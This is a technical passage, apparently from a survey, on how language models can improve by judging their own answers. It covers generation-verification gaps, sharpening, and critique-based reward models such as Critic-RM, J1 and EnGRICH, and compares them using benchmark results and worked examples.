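On factual questions, even the largest model gained almost nothing from judging its own answers, because it had either learned the fact or it hadn't. On Sudoku, where checking a filled grid is much easier than filling one, selection almost tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't help the smaller models. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning to check a grid, which they had probably seldom seen done in pretraining, unlike checks on mathematics. So an answer that is easy to verify in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

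When Song and colleagues repeated the procedure on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. For the 7B model, they also tracked the chance that at least one of a set of answers was right. This chance rose from round to round when the set was small but fell when it was large. The model had become more likely to give its usual answer and less likely to produce a rare correct one, perhaps because the judge wrongly filtered out such answers.

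Combining different kinds of judgement helped somewhat. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points, while combining three methods and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7. The methods' verdicts were only weakly correlated, so each caught some errors the others missed.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge might be in the model's self-reward, which is any score it can compute for its own answers without outside help, such as an answer's probability or the model's verdict when prompted as a judge. Sharpening means training the model to put most of its probability on the answers with the highest self-reward. It improves the model only if these answers also tend to be better.

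The simplest self-reward is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. A language model can fail to give its own most probable answer because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it chooses opening A with probability 0.6 and opening B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely endings, so each full answer has a probability of 0.06. B has one ending with a probability of 0.9, so that full answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, leads to A and one of the 6% answers. Ordinary sampling gives the 36% answer about one time in three. But if the model samples ten answers and keeps the most probable, it returns the 36% answer almost 99% of the time. Training on the selected answers can then make the model give the 36% answer on the first try.

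This only works if the best answer turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability the original model gives to its top-rated answer. In the example, 1/p is about 2.8, but it would be a million if that answer had a probability of one in a million. They prove that for any method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better under further assumptions about the model.

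These theorems concern how to reach the answer the model rates highest, not whether that answer is right. Huang and colleagues tested the second question by having models write 50 answers to each prompt and keeping the most probable. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. More samples sometimes made the results worse. Some models were too poor at the task for their probabilities to be a good guide. In other cases the method selected short answers, which leave out the reasoning but are more probable because they contain fewer words.

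Huang and colleagues then trained two small models on the selected answers. At the best point during training, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy was 19% higher in relative terms on MATH than with greedy decoding before training, but only 2% higher on GSM8K. The experiments did not test written verdicts as a self-reward, so they support the general mechanism more than they support critiques.

A later experiment did use written verdicts. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 models logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They had the model judge its own solutions several times, then trained it to prefer the ones it usually accepted. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% after one round of training with true labels. The chance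 that at least one of 32 attempts was right barely changed. As the sharpening account predicts, the model had become better at giving solutions it could already find, but it could solve hardly any puzzles that it couldn't solve before.

Written feedback helped the larger model more. In a variant where the model revised solutions it had rejected, the 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8%, close to its 53.6% with true labels. The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revision, and its feedback often led it to change correct solutions into wrong ones.

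### How solver and verifier converge

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, modelled the whole course of such training with two equations. The solver is the model giving a single answer, and the verifier is the same model choosing among several. Each has an uncertainty, U_s for the solver and U_v for the verifier, which is the average negative log probability of the answers it gives. Lower is better. The gap between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives the improvement of both:

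dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants that Sun and colleagues fit to each training run. Because α is larger than β, the solver improves faster than the verifier and the gap narrows. Progress slows as the gap narrows and stops when G reaches b/k, which need not be zero.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and b/k is 0.5. If the solver starts at 10 and the verifier at 7, the gap shrinks from 3 to 0.5, and the two end at 5 and 4.5. If the verifier starts at 8 instead, the solver stops at 7. A model can therefore improve more when its verifier starts further ahead of its solver, but in both cases the starting values and the constants set the limit.

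The equations fit ten rounds of training well for the small models that Sun and colleagues tested. One of these models, Phi-4-mini, went from 30% to 45% on the MATH problems it trained on. But the equations describe the curves without deriving them from how neural networks learn. The rising accuracy is more persuasive evidence than the falling uncertainty, because training directly raises the probability of the selected answers, and so uncertainty could fall even if a model was becoming more confident in its mistakes.

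Sun and colleagues also added a limited number of answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. This raised final accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with self-improvement alone. On GSM8K, where the small models had already reached almost 90%, it made little difference to Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 0.8 points. It mattered little whether the outside answers were added early or late. The benefit seems to depend on whether the outside source is much better than the model's own selection on that task.

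### When there is a gap on facts

Models may still be better at checking facts than recalling them, despite Song and colleagues' near-zero result for trivia. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap. A computational gap exists where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists where a model can recognise good writing it couldn't produce. A factual gap exists where a model can recognise a fact it can't recall, much as a person may pick a name from a list after failing to remember it. Much of what reward models score is closer to the aesthetic kind, which is the hardest to measure because there is no agreed right answer.

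Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, so that they could control what the models had seen. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of these facts, and tested throughout training whether each model could state a fact and whether it could verify it by telling the true statement from a false one. Every model learned to verify before it learned to state. With too little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither. With somewhat more, it could only verify the fact, and with enough, it could usually do both. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap between verifying and stating reopened, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

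Models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families showed the same pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They did well on share prices, which many sources report, less well on basketball scores, and poorly on winning lottery numbers. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall or overall verification, which fits the argument that computation can't replace missing facts.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. As a judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. By the odds formula, keeping only the scores it accepts would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the incorrect scores. The model would probably accept more of its own wrong answers, because it would judge them with the same faulty memory that produced them. This may be why Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own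 answers, found almost no gain on trivia. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether training on such verdicts improves a model.

Verification can also fall behind generation. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in an invented fact and continued training, the models switched to giving the new answer, but as judges they still accepted the old one too. Such a judge can't help the policy choose between the two, and could approve an outdated answer that the policy no longer gives. This happened because the new training data stated the new answer without saying that the old one was wrong, an omission that is also common in news and reference works.

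The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the gap is not universal, and that models asked to correct themselves without outside feedback can make their answers worse.

### Who judges the critiques?

So far the judge has stayed fixed while the policy improved. Improving the judge is harder. In the worked example, it would have to accept more than 80% of right answers or fewer than 40% of wrong ones. To improve it directly, a developer has to know which of its verdicts were mistaken, and the judge can't supply that information.

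A critic can remove some of its random errors on its own. Suppose it writes three critiques of each answer and its mistakes are independent across them. The majority verdict then accepts 90% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, which raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 75% to 79%. Training the critic to give the majority verdict in a single critique would be sharpening applied to judgement. But this would leave its consistent errors in place, and they may outnumber the random ones, since averaging several critiques helped Ankner and colleagues' model only slightly.

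A human label can also show whether a critique's verdict was right, but not whether the faults it describes are real or whether it missed a more serious one. Something has to judge the critique itself, and if the judge is another copy of the model, its judgment needs checking too.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had people write and assess summaries of short texts, then trained language models on all the resulting tasks together. Each model learned to write summaries, say whether a summary had a flaw, describe flaws, and judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. The same model was therefore both policy and critic, so the two were equally strong.

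The model's critiques of its own summaries helped people find faults in them. Human reviewers found faults in 54% of the summaries without the critiques and 78% with them. Some of these faults were minor, and the reviewers may have accepted some invalid critiques, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. People decided which critiques to believe, so the process still depended on human judgment.

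Saunders and colleagues then asked whether a model can describe every flaw it can detect. They compared three abilities on one scale:

- Generation: how good is a single answer?
- Discrimination: how good is the better of two answers, if the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer is flawed makes the choice?
- Critique: how good is the better of two answers, if the model criticises both and a person chooses by how serious the valid criticisms are?

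If the model is better at discrimination than at critique, it can tell that an answer is poor but can't point out why. The comparison also covered tasks where a program could check both answers and critiques. One was 3-SAT, where the model has to make every clause of a logical formula true and a critique has to name a false clause.

Using discrimination or critique to choose among several answers gave better results than taking a single answer, unless the model couldn't do the task at all. Discrimination worked better than critique on summaries and 3-SAT, but worse on six-digit addition and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but the gap between discrimination and critique on that task stayed about the same.

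The comparison isn't perfectly even. It favours critique in that the model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in and let a person or program reject it. But a discriminator may detect signs of a poor summary that wouldn't make valid criticisms, such as the writing style of a careless annotator.

Still, the result suggests that a reward model may lose information it has about an answer if it bases its score only on the written critique. A hybrid that computes its score from both the answer and the critique can keep some of that information, but the score may then depend on factors the critique doesn't mention.

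Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their summaries. Revisions based on a critique appeared to beat revisions without one, but only when the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without critiques and picking the best may have worked even better. A model can therefore revise somewhat better by selecting among its own critiques, but it isn't clear that critiques were the best use of the extra computation.

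People are imperfect judges of critiques too. When Saunders and colleagues asked which of two critiques was more helpful, annotators agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about the summaries. A misleading critique of a good answer can look like a sound critique of a poor one. For some questions, judging the critique may be as hard as judging the answer. For example, a critique of a climate policy may rest on an economic forecast that is no easier to check than the policy.

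Automatic checks of self-improvement also have a theoretical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats a self-improving system as a program that proposes changes to itself, with a gate that must accept or reject each change in finite time. If the programs can run without limit and a proposal can refer to itself, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Time limits and a finite number of proposals make a reliable gate possible, but it guarantees improvement only on the score it measures. If that score is the critic's own judgement, the gate will accept changes that exploit the critic's errors as improvements.

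## What do self-generated critiques add when humans label the preferences?

When people have marked the better answer in each pair, a developer can compare each critique's verdict with the human label and discard the critiques that disagree. This label filtering doesn't require a stronger model. Yu and colleagues at Meta used it in their method, Critic-RM, which was three to four points more accurate on RewardBench than a scalar reward model trained on the same preference data. However, a critique can still pass the check if it favors the right answer for a bad reason.

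### How Critic-RM works

Critic-RM turns a single language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, into both a critic and a reward model. The model writes ten critiques of each answer in a preference pair, each with a score from 1 to 10.

Yu and colleagues next use the human labels to filter the pairs. They keep a pair in the training set if the ten scores for the chosen answer have a higher average than the ten for the rejected answer. Otherwise they drop the pair and its twenty critiques. This test is coarse because it compares only averages. A pair with averages of 7.1 and 6.9 passes even if one critique's score for the chosen answer was 4 and another's score for the rejected answer was 9.

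The model then refines the surviving critiques without the labels. In the ranking variant, it grades each critique from 1 to 10, and only the best two per answer remain. In the summarisation variant, it reads all ten critiques of an answer and combines them. This should keep the points that many critiques share and drop isolated mistakes.

Finally, Yu and colleagues fine-tune the model to write critiques and to score answers. The critique loss is the average negative log probability of the critiques that remain, so it falls as the model becomes more likely to write them. The reward loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that each score now depends on the critique as well as the answer. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ with critique z⁺, and a rejected answer y⁻ with critique z⁻:

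reward loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺, z⁺) − r(x, y⁻, z⁻)))))

A weight λ, which changes with the training step t, combines the two:

total loss = λ(t) × critique loss + (1 − λ(t)) × reward loss

Training makes two passes through the data, each T steps long:

λ(t) = 1 in the first pass (t < T)

λ(t) = 1 − 0.9 × (t − T)/T in the second pass (T < t < 2T)

The first pass therefore trains only critique writing. Halfway through the second, the weights are 0.55 for critiques and 0.45 for rewards, and by the end they are 0.1 and 0.9. Yu and colleagues use this schedule because critique writing benefits from many varied examples, while reward models tend to overfit if they are trained on the same pairs more than once. Accuracy was lower when they kept the weights constant or trained the rewards first, and more than two passes brought no further gain.

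### How much the critiques added

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. The two judges had no extra training. All the other models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same preference data.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B as judge | 97.2% | 70.2% | 86.0% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B as judge | 97.2% | 74.6% | 87.1% | 77.6% | 84.1% |
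| Standard reward model | 98.3% | 74.5% | 83.8% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| CLoud | 98.0% | 75.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 94.1% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| Critic-RM, ranked, average of 32 critiques | 97.2% | 80.0% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 91.0% |

With one critique per answer, the two variants beat the standard reward model by 3.2 and 4.1 points. In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report improvements of 3.7% to 7.3%, but these are relative gains (89.6 is 3.7% more than 86.4). The 7.3% comes from the comparison with the untrained 405B judge.

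Most of the improvement comes from safety. The ranking variant gained more than ten points on safety, five on Chat Hard and under three on reasoning, and lost a little on ordinary chat. Without the safety section, its average lead over the standard model would be 2.3 points, and the summarisation variant's would be about one. The standard model's safety score was unusually low, below even the untrained judge's, so part of the gain recovers ability lost in scalar training.

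The results were similar on CrossEval, a set of 1,181 answer pairs covering English, reasoning, coding, tool use and combinations of these. The standard reward model scored 70.1%, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 71.8% as a judge without further training. The two Critic-RM variants scored 73.0% and 74.7%, close to the 405B judge's 75.2%. On two other datasets that Critic-RM had not trained on, it beat the standard model by one to three points. The largest gain was on SHP, a set of Reddit answers, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 67.9%.

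Critic-RM's critiques also helped most when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the training data, the standard model scored 81.5% on RewardBench, while Critic-RM with summarised critiques scored 87.7%, higher than the standard model trained on all the data. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points with 30% of the data, 3.6 with half and 3.2 with all of it. Other critique-based methods also beat the standard model with a tenth of the data. CLoud scored 85.9%, and a version of the method from *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* scored 86.3%. Critiques probably help most when labels are scarce because the language model could already judge 84.0% of the pairs correctly, whereas a scalar model has to relearn much of that ability from the labels.

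Training also improved the critiques. CriticBench tests whether a model can tell correct solutions from flawed ones in mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Before training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had an F1 score of 80.8, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors reported. After training, the two Critic-RM variants scored 88.3 and 87.9, slightly above the 405B model's 87.0. When the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected the solutions using Critic-RM's summarised critiques, 74.3% of its final answers were right, compared with 67.0% when it used the 70B model's critiques from before training. Every CriticBench task has a definite answer, so these results don't show whether critiques of essays or advice improved.

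### What Critic-RM leaves open

Critic-RM uses no teacher model for its critiques, but it depends heavily on outside labels. Most came from public datasets of human preferences, including Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different companies' chatbots. For mathematics, the 8B and 70B Llama models generated several solutions to each problem, which were checked against an answer key. Yu and colleagues also generated safety prompts, but they don't explain in the main text who or what labelled the resulting pairs.

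The filter was essential, as accuracy was poor, particularly on Chat Hard, when Yu and colleagues trained on every pair. But dropping the pairs that failed the filter also improved the standard reward model, which never sees a critique, presumably because some of those pairs had unreliable labels. It isn't clear whether the standard model that scored 86.4% was trained on the filtered pairs, so cleaner data may explain part of Critic-RM's lead.

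Dropping pairs can also remove useful training examples. If the model misjudges a pair because of a consistent blind spot, all ten critiques may fail in the same way. The filter then removes the pair, so the reward model never trains on an accurate human label that could have corrected the blind spot.

Yu and colleagues ran Critic-RM for one round, on one language model, so their results don't show whether a better critic would produce still better training data. They mention repeated training as future work. They also report no experiment that trained a policy on Critic-RM's scores. The closest is the correction test on CriticBench, where the 8B model received the critiques as input but wasn't trained on them. The results support two of the four possible meanings of "improves without a stronger teacher". The method beat a scalar model trained on the same labels, and it beat the untrained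 judge. The other two, that the gains continue over more rounds and that they carry over to a policy, remain untested.

### What a label can filter out

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a critique can pick the right answer and still be unreliable. The prompt is "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision." In the chosen answer, a construction manager faces delays, extends the deadline and increases the budget. In the rejected answer, a software manager finds and fixes a serious bug. The standard reward model and CLoud both scored the rejected answer higher. Critic-RM gave the chosen answer 0.97 and the rejected one 0.07, and its critique correctly described the rejected answer as a story about solving a problem rather than making a decision.

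Its other comments are less convincing. It criticised the rejected answer for being fictional, but the chosen answer is equally fictional, since no chatbot has managed a construction project. It also found no inconsistencies in the chosen answer, even though the project described there can't meet its deadline but finishes on time. A label filter would keep both critiques despite these faults, because the verdict is right.

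Suppose a model writes 100 critiques, each comparing two answers, and we keep only those whose verdict matches the human label. Half of the critiques are sound, meaning they identify the considerations that make one answer better. Sound critiques reach the right verdict 90% of the time, and unsound ones do so 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The filter therefore keeps 45 sound critiques and 25 unsound ones. This raises the sound share from 50% to 64%, but more than a third of the training examples still teach bad reasoning.

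The result depends on how often a bad reason leads to the right verdict.

| Unsound critiques with the right verdict | Sound critiques kept | Unsound critiques kept | Share sound after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 50% | 45 | 25 | 64% |
| 80% | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| 95% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |

The first row resembles a mathematics problem where the model has to state the answer instead of choosing between two options. Faulty reasoning rarely produces the correct number, so checking the number removes almost all of it. The third row could describe a critic that always praises the longer answer, in a dataset where people prefer the longer answer 80% of the time. In the last row, the shortcut predicts the labels better than sound reasoning does, so filtering makes the critiques slightly worse.

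Mistaken labels weaken the filter further. If a fifth of the labels in the coin-toss case were wrong, the filter would accept only 74% of the sound critiques, and the share of accepted critiques that are sound would drop from 64% to 60%.

Labels can still teach the model something it didn't know, such as that a company's customers prefer short answers, but to learn this, some of its critiques must already object to padding. If none of the critiques mentions the decisive fault, the filter has no useful critiques to keep.

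### Was CLoud's teacher an advantage?

Unlike Critic-RM, CLoud originally learned to write critiques from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues retrained it on their own preference pairs, starting from the same 70B model as Critic-RM. The retrained CLoud scored 87.6% on RewardBench, or 88.5% with 32 critiques, two to three points below Critic-RM. They attribute the gap to CLoud having no step for improving the critiques it learns from.

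It isn't clear which model wrote the critiques for the retrained CLoud, so we can't conclude that a model's own critiques, if well selected, are more useful than a stronger model's. The 405B model also might not have been a much better teacher than the 70B model on this benchmark, since it was only 0.1 points more accurate when both acted as judges, though it was clearly better at finding errors on CriticBench. A fair test would apply the same filtering and ranking to both models' critiques and train one reward model on each set.

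CLoud's advantage over scalar models also looks smaller in other researchers' experiments. Ankner and colleagues reported gains of about five points on RewardBench, while Yu and colleagues found a gain of 1.2 points. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained CLoud on Google's Gemma-2-27B and compared it with a scalar model of the same size. CLoud's four benchmark scores averaged 68.7%, and the scalar model's averaged 68.6%.

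### Rewarding the right verdict

Critic-RM applies its filter once, to critiques the model wrote before training, while reinforcement learning applies the same test throughout training. The judge writes several critiques of the same pair and earns a reward for each one whose verdict matches the label. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then makes critiques that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The three judges described below (DeepSeek-GRM, J1 and EnGRICH) all use GRPO.

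Repeating the test can raise the share of sound critiques further than applying it once. In the coin-toss case, each round multiplies the odds that a critique is sound by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If these rates stayed the same, the share of sound critiques would rise from 50% to 64%, then 76%, then 85%. But if a shortcut such as praising the longer answer matches the label 95% of the time, each round makes that shortcut more common too.

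Liu and colleagues built the judge DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma-2-27B. For each prompt, it writes principles for judging the answers, then writes a critique based on them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Its training begins with a filter much like Critic-RM's. Liu and colleagues sample several critiques for each set of answers and discard those whose scores disagree with the label. They also discard examples on which every critique's scores agree with the label, because these are too easy.

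The model almost never reached the right verdict on some examples, so Liu and colleagues added the correct verdict to some of the prompts. The critiques then usually agreed with the label, but the model sometimes skipped the analysis that should have led to the verdict, especially on reasoning tasks. This is the same problem as in the worked example, and it is one of the reasons Liu and colleagues give for adding reinforcement learning, where the judge has to find the verdict by itself. The reward is +1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise.

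In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help. With principles it wrote itself, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.0% on Chat Hard but fell from 56.1% to 55.8% on a test of following precise instructions. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles on either test. When Gemma used only the GPT-4o principles that had led to correct verdicts, it scored 68.0% on Chat Hard and 57.3% on the instruction test. Selecting those principles required the test labels, so these scores indicate how much good principles could help but don't measure what a judge can achieve by itself.

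GPT-4o was stronger than Gemma, but it wrote principles only for this experiment. The source of the critiques used in the first stage of training matters more. Liu and colleagues say these came from "pretrained" reward models, but don't name the models when describing the method. The reinforcement learning stage uses the judge's own critiques, but the judge may have learned from a larger model before that.

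The evidence is mixed on whether DeepSeek-GRM is more accurate than a scalar model. Liu and colleagues report that it outperforms existing methods on several benchmarks. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists its results on PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences from Chatbot Arena with questions that have correct answers. DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2%, and 65.2% when it judged each pair 32 times and a second reward model guided the vote. DeepSeek's scalar model of the same size, trained on the same number of preference pairs, scored 67.5%.

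### J1 and the comparison with a distilled judge

J1, from Meta, replaces human labels with labels that follow from how the data were made. Its 22,000 training pairs come from 17,000 chat prompts and 5,000 mathematics problems. For mathematics, the worse answer is one that doesn't match the answer key. For chat, it is an answer to a distorted version of the prompt. This technique comes from Self-Taught Evaluators, an earlier method that also avoids human labels.

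Whitehouse and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders. It earned a reward only if it picked the better answer both times, which discouraged it from favouring whichever answer came first. With no example critiques to imitate, the judge learned by trial and error to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers against it.

The table compares four models. The first is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the starting point, before further training. The second is a Llama model of the same size trained on 800,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The last is DeepSeek-R1 itself.

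| Benchmark | Untrained Llama | Distilled from R1 | J1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 86.9% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 80.8% | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.6% | 46.0% | 60.0% | 68.9% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.7% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 76.5% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.9% | 66.1% | 66.3% | 68.0% |

J1 beat the distilled model on every benchmark, so training with reliable labels helped more in this case than imitating a much stronger model. But the comparison favours J1, because the distilled model learned general reasoning and was never trained specifically as a judge. DeepSeek-R1 did better than J1 on every benchmark except RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to report, so J1's score on it is probably slightly inflated.

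The last row matters most for preference modelling. The larger J1 gained 7.2 points on questions with correct answers but only 0.4 on human preferences. The smaller J1, built from an 8B Llama model, improved on human preferences from 56.4% to 60.3%. One possible explanation is that the larger model had little left to learn about taste from these labels. An answer to the wrong question is obviously worse, while Chatbot Arena users often choose between two answers that both address the prompt.

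No stronger model wrote J1's critiques, but one may have helped write the answers in its training data. Whitehouse and colleagues say only that "an LLM" produced the distorted prompts and the worse answers. The data came from EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta project that trained a 70B judge on the same pairs with a different algorithm. That judge scored 67.9% on PPE overall, compared with 69.6% for J1, but was slightly ahead on RewardBench, at 93.8%.

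### Adding human reasons

Several methods from 2026 are designed to assess the critique as well as the verdict. *ReflectRM* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to compare two critiques of the same pair of answers and choose the more insightful, accurate and fair one. Critique quality is the right thing to assess, but the comparison is only as reliable as the judge.

*EnGRICH* describes four other methods. RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF reward critiques that agree with the reasons people gave for their choices. R-Align has a judge compare critiques with reference explanations. Rubric-ARM trains one model to write grading criteria and another to apply them, but rewards both only for correct verdicts.

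EnGRICH itself starts from the problem that there are only two possible verdicts, so a poor critique often reaches the right one. Its 60,000 training pairs all have preference labels, and 12,000 also have critiques written by people. From these, an auxiliary model learns to produce a rubric for each pair: a short list of specific points that a good critique should make, such as that answer B gets a multiplication wrong. A second auxiliary model checks the judge's critique against the rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

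critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives this score as a bonus if its verdict is correct, so two critiques with the right verdict can now earn different rewards. If the verdict is wrong, the judge receives no bonus, however well written the critique is.

The rubrics also help when all eight of the judge's critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict. The critiques then earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. EnGRICH picks one and has the judge revise it. The prompt includes the rubric and shows which points were missing or incorrect, but doesn't reveal the right verdict. If the revised critique reaches that verdict, it replaces the original in the training data.

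The most informative comparison is with a judge trained with GRPO on the same pairs but rewarded only for its format and verdict. The figures are averages over seven reward-model benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| GRPO, verdict labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

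Verdict labels alone produced 48% of EnGRICH's total gain for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one. Using human critiques doesn't guarantee the rest of that gain. Imitating the critiques directly made the smaller model worse, and RM-NLHF, which also uses human critiques during reinforcement learning, did about as well as verdict labels alone.

EnGRICH's advantage depended on applying the human criteria to pairs that had only a preference label. When the rubric bonus and guided revisions applied only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 67.4%, the same as with verdict labels alone. It also did no better than with verdict labels alone when the rubric writer stopped learning after its initial training. During the main training, the rubric writer is rewarded for rubrics that rank critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. Preference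 labels therefore help train the model that assesses the critiques, which increases the benefit from each human critique.

The experiments also give a rough measure of how often correct verdicts rest on poor reasons. GPT-5.5 compared the judges' critiques with human ones and counted a critique as unreliable if it shared no more than half of the human critique's core argument. The Gemma judge gave unreliable critiques for 25.8% of its correct verdicts without the rubric bonus and 17.1% with it. A label filter would have accepted all of these critiques because their verdicts were correct. However, this measure treats the human critique as the standard, so it could count a critique as unreliable for making a valid argument that the human didn't think of.

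EnGRICH also tests policy training, which Critic-RM does not. For each Gemma3-12B judge, it trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 100 steps on the judge's verdicts, then evaluates the policy on three benchmarks. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare the policy's answers with another model's.

| Policy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
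|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.8% | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 83.7% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| Trained with the EnGRICH judge | 87.1% | 42.8% | 21.4% |

Training with the verdict-only judge improved the policy on the two tests graded by a language model, but made it slightly worse at following explicit instructions. Training with the EnGRICH judge improved all three scores. However, the judge was three times the policy's size, so these results don't show that a critic no stronger than the policy would have the same effect.

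EnGRICH also relies on a stronger teacher. Qwen3.7-Max, a much more capable model, turned the human critiques into the rubrics that trained the rubric writer and produced the labels that trained the checker. The developer of the strongest model would have to use its own model for both jobs. That may be feasible, because extracting the main points of a human-written critique should be easier than judging the answers unaided. The checker improved only marginally with more human critiques, which suggests that an ordinary language model might do the checking without special training. But none of the reported results come from a version in which the model being trained replaced Qwen3.7-Max.

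## Can deliberately flawed answers replace human labels?

Filtering critiques by label requires knowing which answer is better, and most of the labels so far have come from people. A developer can instead make one answer in each pair worse on purpose, so the better answer is known without human labels. The judge can then learn from its own critiques that pick the better answer. On RewardBench, a judge trained on such pairs slightly outscored one trained on human labels. But its agreement with people improved much less, and a critic that learns to spot planted flaws may still miss the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

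### Building a pair with a known winner

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) get the worse answer to a user's question (say, how to get red wine out of a wool rug) by having a model answer a slightly different question.

1. A model answers the question. It recommends blotting the stain and dabbing it with cold water. This becomes the chosen answer.
2. The model writes a similar question, such as how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and answers that one well. It recommends a stain remover and a hot wash. This becomes the rejected answer, because a hot wash would ruin the rug.
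3. The judge sees the rug question with both answers in random order and writes 15 critiques, each ending in a verdict. Say that 11 of them prefer the cold water.
4. The developer discards the four critiques with the wrong verdict and picks one of the other 11 at random. If all 15 had been wrong, the pair would have dropped out.
5. The original model trains on the critiques selected from thousands of pairs. The resulting judge writes the critiques for the next round, which starts from the original model again.

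The label records how the model produced each answer. The judge isn't shown this, so it has to determine from the text alone which answer fits the question. But a model can only plant faults that it can identify as faults. If a company's customers want short answers and the model hasn't been given that information, it won't pad an answer to make it worse.

Asking a model directly for a bad answer works less well than altering the question. When Wang and colleagues asked directly, the judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench after one round, against 83.8% with altered questions. They don't explain the difference, but models may plant faults that are too easy to see. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of whether models can find errors in scientific papers, reports that in early experiments, models asked to plant errors sometimes made only superficial or stylistic ones. The researchers then had the models plant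 errors that undermined each paper's main claims.

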